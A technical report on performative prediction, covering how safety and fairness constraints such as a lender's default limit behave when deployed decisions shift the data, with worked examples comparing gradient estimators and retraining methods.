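# Constrained learning when decisions change the data: safety and fairness constraints under performative distribution shift

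## Predictions that change their own data, and constraints on them

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose deployment changes the data they are later used on. Suppose a lender trains a credit rule on past loans and must keep defaults among approved applicants below 5 percent. The rule meets this limit on the past data, where 45 of 1,000 approved applicants default. Applicants then learn what raises a score. Some close unused credit lines or move debt between accounts, which improves their scores without making them likelier to repay, and the lender approves 100 people it would previously have rejected. If a fifth of them default, the lender has 65 defaults on 1,100 loans, or 5.9 percent, and breaks the limit without having changed the rule. A cap on the gap in approval rates between two groups can fail in the same way if one group can adjust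 more easily.

These are toy numbers, but lending is the field's standard example. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework with a bank that predicts an applicant is risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In that example the feedback changes whether applicants repay, whereas in the example with the closed credit lines it changes their features.

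### The distribution map and its sensitivity

Let θ denote the decision, here the parameters of the credit rule, and let Z denote the data on one applicant, which are the features and whether the loan goes bad. Ordinary learning theory assumes that Z is drawn from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of Z once decision θ is in force. That distribution is called the *induced distribution* of θ. The lender usually doesn't know the map, and learns about it only by deploying rules and seeing who applies.

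The map depends only on the rule currently deployed. If the lender deploys the same rule in March and again in October, the population is the same both times, whatever rule ran in between. The definition also ignores the time people need to react. This is a real simplification for loans, since applicants may take years to settle into a response, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out.

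Most guarantees need some limit on how strongly the population reacts. The usual one is the *sensitivity* ε, a number for which

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of decisions θ and θ′.

W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand with total mass one, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is mass times the distance it moves. If every applicant's score rises by 3 points, the distance is 3. If only a tenth of them gain those 3 points, it is 0.3. So ε bounds how far the data move per unit change in the decision. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) interpret ε as growing with the number of users in the case of a traffic app, and with how easily features can be altered in the case of people gaming a classifier.

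Perdomo and colleagues built a simulated lender in which ε has this second meaning. They started from a real credit-scoring dataset and let each applicant trade a lower predicted default risk against a quadratic cost of changing features. An applicant's best response is to shift the manipulable features from x to x − εθ, while the repayment outcome stays the same. This distribution map is a *location family*, meaning that the decision shifts the data linearly, Z = Z₀ + Aθ.

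### Stable points, optimal points and retraining

The *performative risk* of a decision is its expected loss on the distribution it induces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; Z)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data, and this gives two different ideas of a good decision. A *stable point* is best for the distribution it induces when that distribution is held fixed, so a lender that retrains there gets the same rule back. An *optimal point* has the lowest performative risk, counting its own effect on the data (and, once there are constraints, the lowest among the decisions that satisfy them).

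Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal points can differ. A feature X is +1 or −1, the coin comes up heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX under squared loss. Without feedback, the best choice is θ = μ. With feedback, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = ε = 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33, with performative risks of 0.1875 and 0.1833 (own calculation from their formulas). The optimal model's predictions are further from ½ because this makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. The definition of optimality doesn't require the result to be good for the people concerned. A lender that minimises prediction error could, in principle, do so by pushing doubtful borrowers into certain default, which is one reason to want constraints.

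What does a lender reach by simply retraining? Formally, it deploys θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and takes as θₜ₊₁ the decision with the lowest expected loss on those data. The convergence result of Perdomo and colleagues uses two properties of the loss. *Joint smoothness* β bounds how fast the loss's gradient in θ can change when either the decision or a data point moves by one unit. *Strong convexity* γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward in θ. If

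εβ/γ < 1,

retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round shrinks the distance to it by at least the factor εβ/γ. At a factor of one half, ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold.

If the deployed decision moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the gradient of the expected loss by at most εβ. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, the minimiser needs to move by at most εβ/γ to bring the gradient back to zero. When εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining changes the rule by less than the previous one did, and the process converges.

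The condition is tight. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge once ε reaches γ/β, and that if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, no sensitivity is small enough to guarantee convergence. Their counterexample uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. From any starting point except zero, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

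The stable point the lender converges to need not be optimal. If the loss changes by at most L_z per unit change in the data, the stable and optimal points lie within 2L_zε/γ of each other. This bound grows with the strength of the feedback, ε, so it is useful mainly when feedback is weak. Finding the optimal point directly is harder, because the performative risk can be concave even when the loss is strongly convex and εβ/γ is below 1.

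### Where a constraint can lie

The lender's constraint may take several forms, and they differ in how much the feedback can hurt.

A **fixed constraint**, g(θ) ≤ 0, depends only on the decision θ. For example, the lender might cap the weight of any one feature in the score. *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints* (Yan and Cao, 2023) studies fixed constraints where g is known in advance. One of its examples is an investor whose purchases change the returns of the assets, subject to limits on each holding, total investment, illiquidity and portfolio variance. The variance limit is a fixed constraint even though it involves the covariance matrix of the returns, because in a location family the decision shifts average returns without changing that matrix.

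An **induced constraint** of the expectation type takes an average over D(θ). The 5 percent default limit belongs here. If a(X; θ) is the chance that the lender approves an applicant with features X, and Y is 1 for a borrower who would default and 0 otherwise, the limit reads

E[a(X; θ)(Y − 0.05)] ≤ 0, with (X, Y) drawn from D(θ).

In *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Lauand and Dall'Anese (2026) put constraints of the same form on the outputs of engineered systems and test their method on a power grid whose devices respond to price. A decision can satisfy such a constraint on past data and violate it later, even if the decision itself hasn't changed. Many fairness criteria are also constraints of this type.

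A **chance constraint** requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability under D(θ). For example, a lender might require a probability of at least 99 percent that the year's losses stay within its reserves. This is an induced constraint, because a probability is the expectation of an indicator variable, which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. But the jump from 0 to 1 makes optimization harder, because a sample's indicator has zero gradient almost everywhere and the set of acceptable decisions may not be convex.

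*Projection* keeps θ inside the allowed set by moving any θ that steps outside back to the nearest point inside. Perdomo and colleagues use it in their gradient version of retraining, where θ ranges over a closed convex set. For a box, projection means clipping each coordinate, and for a ball it means rescaling. With several curved constraints at once, such as the investor's variance limit on top of the caps, finding the nearest allowed point is itself an optimisation problem, which the algorithm would have to solve every round. Yan and Cao raise this objection to earlier work, which had handled restricted decision sets only by projection. Projection is impossible for an induced constraint when D is unknown, because the set of decisions that satisfy the constraint depends on D.

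### The Lagrangian when the data stay put

The standard alternative turns the constraint into a price. Suppose for now that the data don't react, so the risk is an ordinary function f(θ), and there is one constraint g(θ) ≤ 0. The *Lagrangian* is

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λg(θ), with λ ≥ 0.

The *multiplier* λ is what a unit of violation costs. A *primal-dual method* lowers L in the decision and raises it in the multiplier, in turn, with step size η:

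θₜ₊₁ = Π[θₜ − η(∇f(θₜ) + λₜ∇g(θₜ))]

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + ηg(θₜ))

Π is a projection onto a simple set, such as a box. The Lagrange multiplier increases while the decision violates the constraint and decreases while there is slack, but it never falls below zero.

For data with mean 2, the loss ½(θ − Z)², and the constraint θ ≤ 1, the risk is f(θ) = ½(θ − 2)² up to a constant. The constrained minimum is θ = 1, where the gradient of L vanishes at λ = 1. This multiplier means that loosening the limit from 1 to 1.01 would lower the risk by about 0.01. Starting from zero with η = 0.5, the first ten rounds are as follows.

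| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| λ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.32 |

The decision overshoots the limit because the multiplier starts at zero and has to build up. The decision then overshoots in the other direction, and the decision and multiplier spiral in to (1, 1). A primal-dual method usually finds the right multiplier for a constraint by violating the constraint for a while, which matters a good deal if every round is a real deployment.

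For this to work, a finite multiplier must exist. *Slater's condition* ensures this for convex problems. It requires that some decision satisfy the inequality constraints strictly. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) uses the condition in the usual way, for constraints that need to hold only on average and data that do not react to decisions. Under the condition, the optimal value of the Lagrangian problem equals that of the constrained problem, and a finite multiplier attains it.

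The slack also bounds the optimal multiplier λ*. If a decision θ̄ has slack s > 0, so that g(θ̄) ≤ −s, then f(θ*) ≤ f(θ̄) − λ*s, so λ* ≤ (f(θ̄) − f(θ*))/s. In the example, θ̄ = 0 gives a bound of 1.5, and the true value is 1. Without slack, there may be no finite optimal multiplier, even in one dimension. Suppose we minimise θ subject to θ² ≤ 0. Only θ = 0 is allowed, so the optimal value is 0, but the minimum of θ + λθ² is −1/(4λ), which approaches 0 only as λ goes to infinity.

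Lauand and Dall'Anese assume Slater's condition to confine the multipliers to a bounded set. But when the data react to decisions, the size of that set depends on the unknown distribution map, so they have to run their algorithm with a guess at its size.

Feedback affects the decision step more than the multiplier step. The multiplier step requires only the current value of the constraint, and a lender can estimate its default rate from the loans it has just made. The decision step requires a gradient, which, when the data react, includes a *shift term* that accounts for the decision's effect on the distribution.

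### Regret and cumulative violation

Since the lender can learn about D(θ) only by deploying rules, the rules it tries along the way count as well as the one it ends with. *Regret* adds up their excess risk over T rounds. Jagadeesan and colleagues define it against the optimal point, and Yan and Cao carry the definition over to constrained problems, where θ_PO is the best decision that satisfies g(θ) ≤ 0:

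Reg(T) = Σₜ (E[PR(θₜ)] − PR(θ_PO)).

The aim is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. Regret of order √T is sublinear. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that retraining generally doesn't achieve sublinear regret, because a stable point that isn't optimal adds the same regret every round. In the coin example, that is about 0.004 per round, or 42 after 10,000 rounds.

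*Cumulative violation* is the corresponding sum for the constraint. Yan and Cao define it as Vio(T) = Σₜ g(θₜ), with one sum for each constraint. Both measures are needed because a decision that violates the constraint can have lower risk than any decision that satisfies it. In the table above, round 4 has a loss of 0.03, while the best allowed decision has a loss of 0.5, so judging a method on regret alone would reward it for violating the constraint.

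In the plain sum, slack in one round offsets excess in another, which is a weakness when the sum is used to measure safety. Over the ten rounds of the table, the sum is about 1.3, but the five rounds above the limit alone add up to 2.8. A lender whose default rate is two points over the limit for five years and two points under it for the next five has a cumulative violation of zero.

The multiplier's update gives λₜ₊₁ ≥ λₜ + ηg(θₜ). If the multiplier starts at zero, summing over t shows that Vio(T) is at most λ_{T+1}/η, so one way to bound the violation is to keep the multiplier bounded.

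### How much of the field has no constraints

In 2023, Yan and Cao described all earlier work on performative prediction as unconstrained, apart from cases that projection could handle. The literature has grown a lot since, mostly in other directions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works but gives constrained optimisation one sentence and a table row that also covers games between several deployers. Both papers it cites on the topic are by Yan and Cao. Kehrenberg and colleagues organise their survey around types of distribution map and around algorithms for stable and optimal points. The survey has no section on constraints, none of its 73 references is to Yan and Cao, and it covers fairness in a short paragraph that names three papers.

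These counts probably make the gap look somewhat wider than it is, because Fybish and Susnjak searched for "performative prediction", while control engineers like Lauand and Dall'Anese tend to write about "decision-dependent distributions". The shortage of real data is less likely to be an artifact of the search. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Experiments in this area mostly use synthetic data, or a real dataset with an invented reaction added.

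## Why the gradient is biased: a worked example

When the decision changes the data distribution, the gradient in the decision step of a primal-dual method must include the shift term. The usual estimate, computed from samples of the current deployment, leaves that term out.

Suppose there is one induced constraint, so that the loss and the constraint are both averages over D(θ). The Lagrangian is

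L(θ, λ) = E[ℓ(θ; Z) + λg(θ; Z)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

If D(θ) has a density p_θ(z), this expectation is the integral of (ℓ + λg)p_θ over all z, and θ appears in both factors. The product rule gives one term for each. Since ∇p_θ = p_θ∇log p_θ, both terms are again expectations over D(θ):

∇_θL = E[∇ℓ + λ∇g] + E[(ℓ + λg)∇log p_θ(Z)].

The first expectation is the ordinary term, which measures the effect of changing the decision while the data distribution stays fixed. The second is the shift term. Its factor ∇log p_θ(z), called the *score*, measures how much more common the data point z becomes as the decision changes, so the shift term is large when changing the decision makes data with a high loss or constraint value more common. Yan and Cao give this formula only for the risk, because their constraint is fixed and has no shift term.

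People respond to the deployed rule, not to the multiplier λ, so the density doesn't depend on λ and the gradient with respect to λ is E[g(θ; Z)]. Averaging g over samples from the current deployment therefore estimates this gradient without bias, however strongly the data depend on θ. For the lender, the unbiased estimate is the average of a(X; θ)(Y − 0.05) over applicants. The ratio of defaults to loans would be slightly biased in small samples.

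Averaging ∇ℓ + λ∇g over the same samples estimates only the ordinary term. Samples from one distribution don't show how that distribution would change under another decision, so collecting more of them doesn't help. In *SPRINT-SVRG*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed an algorithm that periodically computes a full gradient and uses it to correct the noisy ones in between. This removes the sampling-noise error from their guarantee, but the algorithm still ends up near a stable point because the gradient it estimates lacks the shift term.

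### How large the missing term can be

To bound the shift term, keep the θ inside the loss and the constraint fixed, and let only the deployed decision φ vary:

M(φ) = E[ℓ(θ; Z) + λg(θ; Z)], with Z drawn from D(φ).

The shift term is the gradient of M at φ = θ. Suppose the loss changes by at most L_z per unit change in the data, and the constraint by at most K. Then ℓ + λg changes by at most L_z + λK. A standard result, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, says that if a function changes by at most c per unit, its averages under two distributions differ by at most c times their Wasserstein-1 distance. That distance is at most ε‖φ − φ′‖, so

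‖shift term‖ ≤ ε(L_z + λK) (own derivation).

*Stochastic Saddle Point Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Wood and Dall'Anese, 2022) uses the same duality to bound how much the ordinary term changes when the deployed decision changes.

Without constraints, weak feedback produces a small bias in the gradient, but with an induced constraint the bias can also grow with the multiplier. A constraint with little slack may need a large multiplier, and then even weak feedback can distort the decision step.

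### Two variables by hand

A city must add enough transport capacity for one unit of new traffic. It can build x₁ units of road and x₂ units of rail, at a cost of ½(x₁² + x₂²). Each unit of road also attracts half a unit of extra traffic, so the city has to satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 + 0.5x₁.

The example and its numbers are this report's own calculations. The data Z is the extra traffic, with mean 0.5x₁. The constraint is E[g] ≤ 0, where g = 1 + Z − x₁ − x₂. Here ε = 0.5 and K = 1, and L_z = 0 because the cost doesn't depend on traffic.

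A planner who uses old traffic data solves the problem with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and builds (0.5, 0.5). The new road then attracts 0.25 units of traffic, and the city is short by that amount.

The planner now runs the biased primal-dual method, which measures traffic after each deployment but leaves out the shift term. Its decision gradient is (x₁ − λ, x₂ − λ). Setting this to zero gives x₁ = x₂ = λ, and the multiplier stops changing when 0.5x₁ + x₂ = 1. The method therefore settles at (2/3, 2/3).

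The true gradient in x₁ is x₁ − λ + 0.5λ, where 0.5λ is the shift term and equals the bound ε(L_z + λK) exactly. Setting the true gradient to zero gives x₁ = 0.5λ and x₂ = λ. The constraint then gives λ = 0.8, so the optimal point is (0.4, 0.8).

| Method | Decision | Multiplier | Violation of the induced constraint | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Biased primal-dual | (2/3, 2/3) | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |
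| Full gradient | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.400 |

The biased method builds too much road because it counts each unit of road as a full unit of relief, when the traffic that the road attracts cancels half of it. Its solution costs 11 percent more than necessary. If each unit of road attracted a full unit of traffic, roads would bring no relief, but the method would still build as much road as rail. It would settle at (1, 1), at a cost of 1, when (0, 1) would be enough, at a cost of 0.5.

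The point (2/3, 2/3) is a stable point. The extra traffic there is 1/3, and if we hold it fixed at that level, the cheapest way to provide 4/3 units of capacity is again (2/3, 2/3). *Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear constraints of this kind, Gx ≤ E[w] with w drawn from a distribution that depends on x, and calls such a point a constrained equilibrium.

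### Why the constraint still holds, and when it might not

The bias costs the city money, but the constraint is still satisfied because the multiplier step, λ ← max(0, λ + ηE[g]), uses the constraint as measured on the current deployment. If the method converges, λ stops changing, so either E[g] = 0, or λ = 0 and E[g] ≤ 0. The induced constraint holds in both cases, regardless of any error in the decision step.

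The method can violate the constraint in the rounds before it settles. Starting from the old-data solution with λ = 0.5 and step size 0.5, the violation is 0.25 in the first two rounds, 0.16 in the third and 0.02 in the fourth, and the constraint first holds in round five. The decision then overshoots and spirals in toward its final value.

The argument also assumes that the multiplier step is unmodified. Lauand and Dall'Anese subtract a quadratic penalty on the multiplier from the Lagrangian because their convergence proof needs the curvature it adds. If the penalty is ½νλ², the multiplier settles where E[g] = νλ, which violates the constraint whenever λ is positive. With ν = 0.1, the city ends up at (0.625, 0.625) and misses the constraint by 0.0625.

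Capping the multiplier can do more damage. With a cap of 0.5, the biased method returns to (0.5, 0.5) and the full violation of 0.25. That cap would be just high enough if traffic didn't respond, so a planner working from old data could easily choose it. Lauand and Dall'Anese suggest a generously large cap, but their bound on the harm from measurement errors increases with the cap.

The method may also fail to converge. Suppose each unit of road attracts two units of traffic, so that building road makes the shortage worse. The biased method raises λ in response to the shortage, and so builds more road and rail in equal amounts. Each extra pair adds two units of capacity and two units of traffic, so the shortage stays at 1 while λ and the cost grow without limit. The solution (0, 1) satisfies the constraint at a cost of only 0.5. Raising λ can't correct the bias, because the missing shift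 term, 2λ, grows with it.

In general, the biased method can correct a violation only if a step against the constraint's ordinary gradient lowers the constraint on the data that the new decision induces. For small steps, this holds whenever εK is smaller than the length of that gradient (own derivation). In the city's case the length is √2, so the condition guarantees the right direction up to about 1.4 units of traffic per unit of road, although the direction doesn't fail until 2.

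### Learning the response from past deployments

To reach (0.4, 0.8), the planner needs an estimate of the shift term. One approach is to assume a parametric model of the data and learn how its parameters depend on the decision. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, do this with performative gradient descent, or PerfGD. They assume that the density has a known form p(z; f(θ)), such as a normal distribution, whose parameters f(θ) depend on the decision in an unknown way. For an unconstrained problem the shift term is then

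(df/dθ)ᵀE[ℓ ∂log p(Z; f)/∂f].

Each deployment gives an estimate of f(θ), such as the sample mean. The algorithm makes its first H updates without the shift term. After that, it compares the current decision and estimate with the previous H pairs and fits the slope df/dθ to the differences by least squares. H should be at least the number of decision parameters. For a Lagrangian, the algorithm replaces ℓ with ℓ + λg and uses the same slope for both terms.

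In a pricing simulation, a seller sets prices for five goods, and average demand falls as prices rise. Retraining keeps every price at the maximum of 5 because it treats demand as fixed, in which case a higher price would always bring in more revenue. Performative gradient descent (PerfGD) first follows the same biased gradient, but reverses direction once it has estimated how demand changes with price, and reaches the optimal prices. Compared with gradient descent without the shift term, PerfGD lowered the performative risk by about 9 percent in a simulated spam filter and by more than a factor of ten in a regression example.

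The formal guarantee is much narrower than these experiments. It covers a single parameter and normally distributed data with fixed variance, and it assumes a bounded loss and a convex performative risk. Small steps magnify the noise in the estimates of f, because the method divides by the difference between successive decisions, but with large steps the slope may change between those decisions. The error bound also scales with the largest value of the loss, so for a Lagrangian it would grow with λ.

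The city example shows another problem with relying on past deployments. If the planner starts with equal amounts of road and rail, the ordinary term treats them alike, and every deployment has x₁ = x₂. Traffic rises by 0.5 when both increase by 1, but these deployments don't show which is responsible. PerfGD's least-squares fit splits the effect evenly, 0.25 each. The next decision therefore also has x₁ = x₂, and the method still settles at (2/3, 2/3), with a multiplier of 0.89 (own calculation).

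### Testing each variable separately

The obvious remedy is to vary road and rail separately. The method in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) does this in every round. Like PerfGD, it assumes a known family of distributions with unknown parameters. For each of the n decision parameters, it deploys the model twice, once with that parameter slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered. It estimates the distribution each time and divides the difference between the estimates by the distance between the two settings. In the city example, this gives the right slopes on average, 0.5 for road and 0 for rail, and so leads to the optimum.

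The guarantee holds for many distributions besides the normal, including Bernoulli, Poisson and log-normal, and doesn't require a convex risk, but the data's parameters must vary smoothly with the decision. For a model with n parameters and b samples per deployment, the mean squared error of the gradient scales roughly as n/b^(2/3). Each step takes 2n + 1 deployments, or 101 for a model with 50 parameters. A variant with fewer deployments per step reuses old slopes and refreshes one parameter at a time, but Hamaguchi and colleagues don't prove that it converges.

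Hamaguchi and colleagues compared the methods on four synthetic problems. In one, the ordinary term of the gradient is zero at the starting point, but the full gradient is not. PerfGD hardly moved because it learns from past movement and there wasn't any, while both versions of the new method came close to the optimum. On a simple location family, fitting a linear model of the response once and then optimising was faster. They warn that when the shift is small, estimation error can overwhelm it. The bias from ignoring a small shift may also be small, at least if the multiplier is moderate.

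### Score-function and pathwise estimates

If the planner knows how the density depends on the decision, a single deployment is enough. The *score-function* estimate averages (ℓ + λg)∇log p_θ(Z) over the samples. It is unbiased but often has a large variance. Subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from ℓ + λg can reduce the variance without changing the expected value, because the score ∇log p_θ(Z) has mean zero.

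A *pathwise* estimate uses a different kind of knowledge. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, write the data as Z = φ(U; θ), where U is what the data would have been without the decision's influence. The planner needs to know the map φ but not the distribution of U. In a location family, the shift term of the Lagrangian becomes

AᵀE[∇_zℓ + λ∇_zg],

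which requires only the matrix A and the current samples. Least squares on past deployments can supply A, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) bounds the gradient error that a wrong A causes.

Cyffers and colleagues compare the two estimates for squared loss and normally distributed data in d dimensions. When the data's mean equals the decision, the variance of the score-function estimate is (d + 2)(d + 4)/4 times that of the pathwise one, which is 3.75 times in one dimension and 2,652 times in 100 dimensions. With the best baseline, the factors are 1.5 and 51 (own calculation from their formulas).

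The pathwise estimate fails when the constraint is a step function of the data, because its gradient with respect to the data is zero almost everywhere. If the lender approves everyone above a cut-off score, the estimate omits the effect of people crossing the cut-off. The score-function estimate still works because it differentiates the density of the data rather than the constraint.

### Treating the population as a black box

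*Derivative-free* methods need no model of the data. The planner picks a random direction u of length one, deploys θ + δu, measures the loss, and estimates the gradient as (d/δ) times the loss times u. Here d is now the number of decision parameters. Directions that increase the loss get more weight, and because people have responded to the perturbed decision, the average of these estimates includes the shift term. For a Lagrangian, the planner measures ℓ + λg. The multiplier needs no perturbation because its gradient is available directly.

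A small bias remains because the method averages over a neighbourhood of θ. *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (2023) bounds it by δ times the Lipschitz constant of the true gradient. A smaller δ reduces the bias but increases the variance. In Wood and Dall'Anese's analysis, the bound on the size of the noise grows as 1/δ² and as the square of the largest payoff. For a Lagrangian, a large multiplier therefore also makes the estimate noisier.

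Measuring at both θ + δu and θ − δu cancels much of the noise. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) proves a bound of order d^4.5/τ⁶ on the samples needed to bring the gradient's size down to τ. The bound is the same for the one-point and two-point versions, but the paper finds that two points often work better in practice. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) lowers the bound to d²/τ⁵. With ten times as many parameters, the new bound grows by a factor of 100, and the earlier one by about 32,000. Hamaguchi and colleagues reach the same order as the new bound with a version of their method that uses random directions. Knowing the family of distributions therefore doesn't improve the worst-case rate, although their method converged faster in the experiments.

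The table below compares the estimates at the city's optimal point (own calculation). It assumes that the extra traffic is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, perturbations have size 0.1, and the planner takes one sample per deployment. The variance is for the gradient in x₁, where the missing shift term is 0.4.

| Estimate | What the planner must know | Deployments per step | Variance |
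|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | Effect of road on traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Score function | Traffic distribution and its dependence on road | 1 | 4.3 |
| Score function with best baseline | The same | 1 | 0.32 |
| Hamaguchi and colleagues | Family of distributions | 5 | 0.32 |
| Derivative-free, one point | Nothing about the distribution | 1 | 34 |
| Derivative-free, two points | Nothing about the distribution | 2 | 0.64 |

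The pathwise variance is zero only because the constraint is linear in traffic. For the one-point method, even unlimited samples at the same deployment would only reduce the variance from 34 to about 33, since nearly all of it comes from the random choice of direction. To reduce it further, the planner would have to average over many deployments, each with real traffic.

Perturbed deployments can also break the constraint. Hamaguchi and colleagues keep θ a distance δ inside the allowed set so that perturbed deployments stay within it, but this requires knowing the set's boundary, which the planner doesn't know for an induced constraint. At (0.4, 0.8) the city has no slack. Of the four test deployments around that point, the two that reduce road or rail by 0.1 leave the city 0.05 and 0.1 units short.

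## Re-solving the problem when the constraint moves

The simplest way to handle an induced constraint is to retrain with the constraint included. The planner deploys a decision, measures the loss and the constraint on the resulting data, solves the constrained problem on those data, and repeats. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, worked out when this converges. They study linear constraints whose right-hand side is an average over the induced distribution:

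Gx ≤ E[w], with w drawn from D_g(x).

Here x is the decision, each row of the matrix G belongs to one constraint, and w is a vector of random limits whose distribution depends on x. The city that must build enough road and rail for the traffic it attracts fits this form, with G = (−1, −1) and w = −(1 + Z). The distribution of the data z in the loss may also depend on x, through a separate map D(x). We write ε for the sensitivity of the data in the loss and ε_g for the sensitivity of the limits. In the city example, ε = 0 and ε_g = 0.5.

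The lender's 5 percent default limit doesn't fit, because the data in that constraint multiply a function of the decision. Lauand and Dall'Anese allow nonlinear constraints, but the linear case is easier to follow.

### Repeated constrained minimisation

Wang and colleagues call the retraining procedure *repeated constrained minimisation*. In each round, the decision xₜ₊₁ minimises E[ℓ(x; z)] subject to Gx ≤ E[w], where both expectations are over the distributions that xₜ induced.

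Problems whose feasible set depends on the solution are called *quasi-variational inequalities*. Wang and colleagues assume that the rows of G are linearly independent, so the feasible set shifts without changing shape. *Solving Quasi-Variational Inequalities Using the Progressive Decoupling of Linkages* (2026) shows that this "moving set" case has a unique solution under conditions that include strong monotonicity, the counterpart of strong convexity.

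For the constrained retraining problem, the corresponding condition is

εβ/γ + Lε_g < 1.

If this condition holds, there is exactly one stable point, and each round shrinks the distance to it by at least the factor on the left.

We can see why by comparing two deployed decisions one unit apart. If the limits stay fixed and only the data in the loss changes, the best decision moves by at most εβ/γ, as in retraining without constraints. If the loss then stays fixed and the limits move, by at most ε_g, the best decision moves by at most a further Lε_g, where L is the furthest it can move per unit change in the limits. When the limits don't depend on the deployed decision, ε_g is zero and the condition is the one Perdomo and colleagues found.

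The constant L has the formula

L = √(β_x/γ)/σ,

where γ and β_x are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the loss, and σ is the smallest singular value of G. With one constraint, σ is just the length of its row. With two constraints that are nearly parallel, σ is close to zero, and a small change in one limit can move the corner where they meet a long way. Exactly parallel constraints violate the independence assumption, which therefore rules out a floor and a cap on the same price. In the city, σ = √2 and the curvature is 1 in every direction, so L is about 0.71 and Lε_g about 0.35.

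Wang and colleagues show with a one-variable example that the condition is tight when only the constraint moves. The planner minimises x² subject to x ≥ kxₜ, where xₜ is the previous decision and k is positive. Here L = 1 and ε_g = k. If x₀ is positive, the planner picks the smallest allowed value each round, so xₜ = kᵗx₀. The decision shrinks to zero if k is below 1, stays at x₀ if k is 1, and grows without bound if k is above 1, even though x = 0 satisfies the constraint it induces and has zero loss. They leave open whether a weaker condition would suffice when the loss and the constraint both react.

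### The city, round by round

Suppose the city's planner starts from the old data, with no extra traffic, and re-solves the problem after each deployment. The figures below are this report's own calculations.

| Round | Road and rail, each | Extra traffic assumed | Extra traffic induced | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.6563 | 0.3125 | 0.3281 | 0.0156 |
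| 4 | 0.6641 | 0.3281 | 0.3320 | 0.0039 |

Each decision satisfies the constraint measured in the previous round but violates the constraint that the decision itself produces. The violation shrinks by a factor of 0.25 each round, faster than the guaranteed 0.35, because only road attracts traffic. The decisions approach (2/3, 2/3), the stable point that the biased primal-dual method also reaches.

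The violations sum to 1/3. Each round's violation is the traffic the city induces minus the traffic it assumed, and the next round assumes the traffic induced in this one. The sum therefore reduces to the final traffic, 1/3, minus the initial assumption, 0. The same cancellation works for any linear constraint of this type. If ξ(x) is E[w] under D_g(x), each round satisfies Gxₜ₊₁ ≤ ξ(xₜ), so the cumulative violation over T rounds is at most ξ(x₀) − ξ(x_T), component by component (own derivation). As long as the decisions stay bounded, this bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but regret grows by about 0.044 per round near the stable point.

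The cancellation also shows how a planner might avoid the violations. If the city starts by assuming half a unit of extra traffic, it builds 0.75 of each, attracts only 0.375, and has capacity to spare. Later rounds reduce the surplus without creating a shortage. However, the first round costs 0.56, compared with 0.44 at the stable point. This approach depends on traffic rising with capacity. If each unit of road removed half a unit of traffic, the city would alternate between building too much and too little, breaking the constraint every second round.

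If each unit of road attracts two units of traffic, re-solving fails in the same way as the biased primal-dual method, and the city is one unit short in every round. For this cost function and constraint, the convergence condition covers responses up to √2 (about 1.41) units of traffic per unit of road, but re-solving works for any response below 2.

### Repeated dual ascent

Repeated constrained minimisation solves a full constrained problem every round, which can be slow for a large model. *Repeated dual ascent*, the second method of Wang and colleagues, replaces this with unconstrained minimisations and a multiplier. Each round has three steps:

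1. Minimise the Lagrangian with the current multiplier λₜ on data from the previous deployment, and deploy the result, xₜ.
2. Minimise the Lagrangian again with the same multiplier, but on the data that xₜ has just induced. Call the result yₜ. The planner doesn't deploy it.
3. Update the multiplier to λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η(Gyₜ − ξ(xₜ))).

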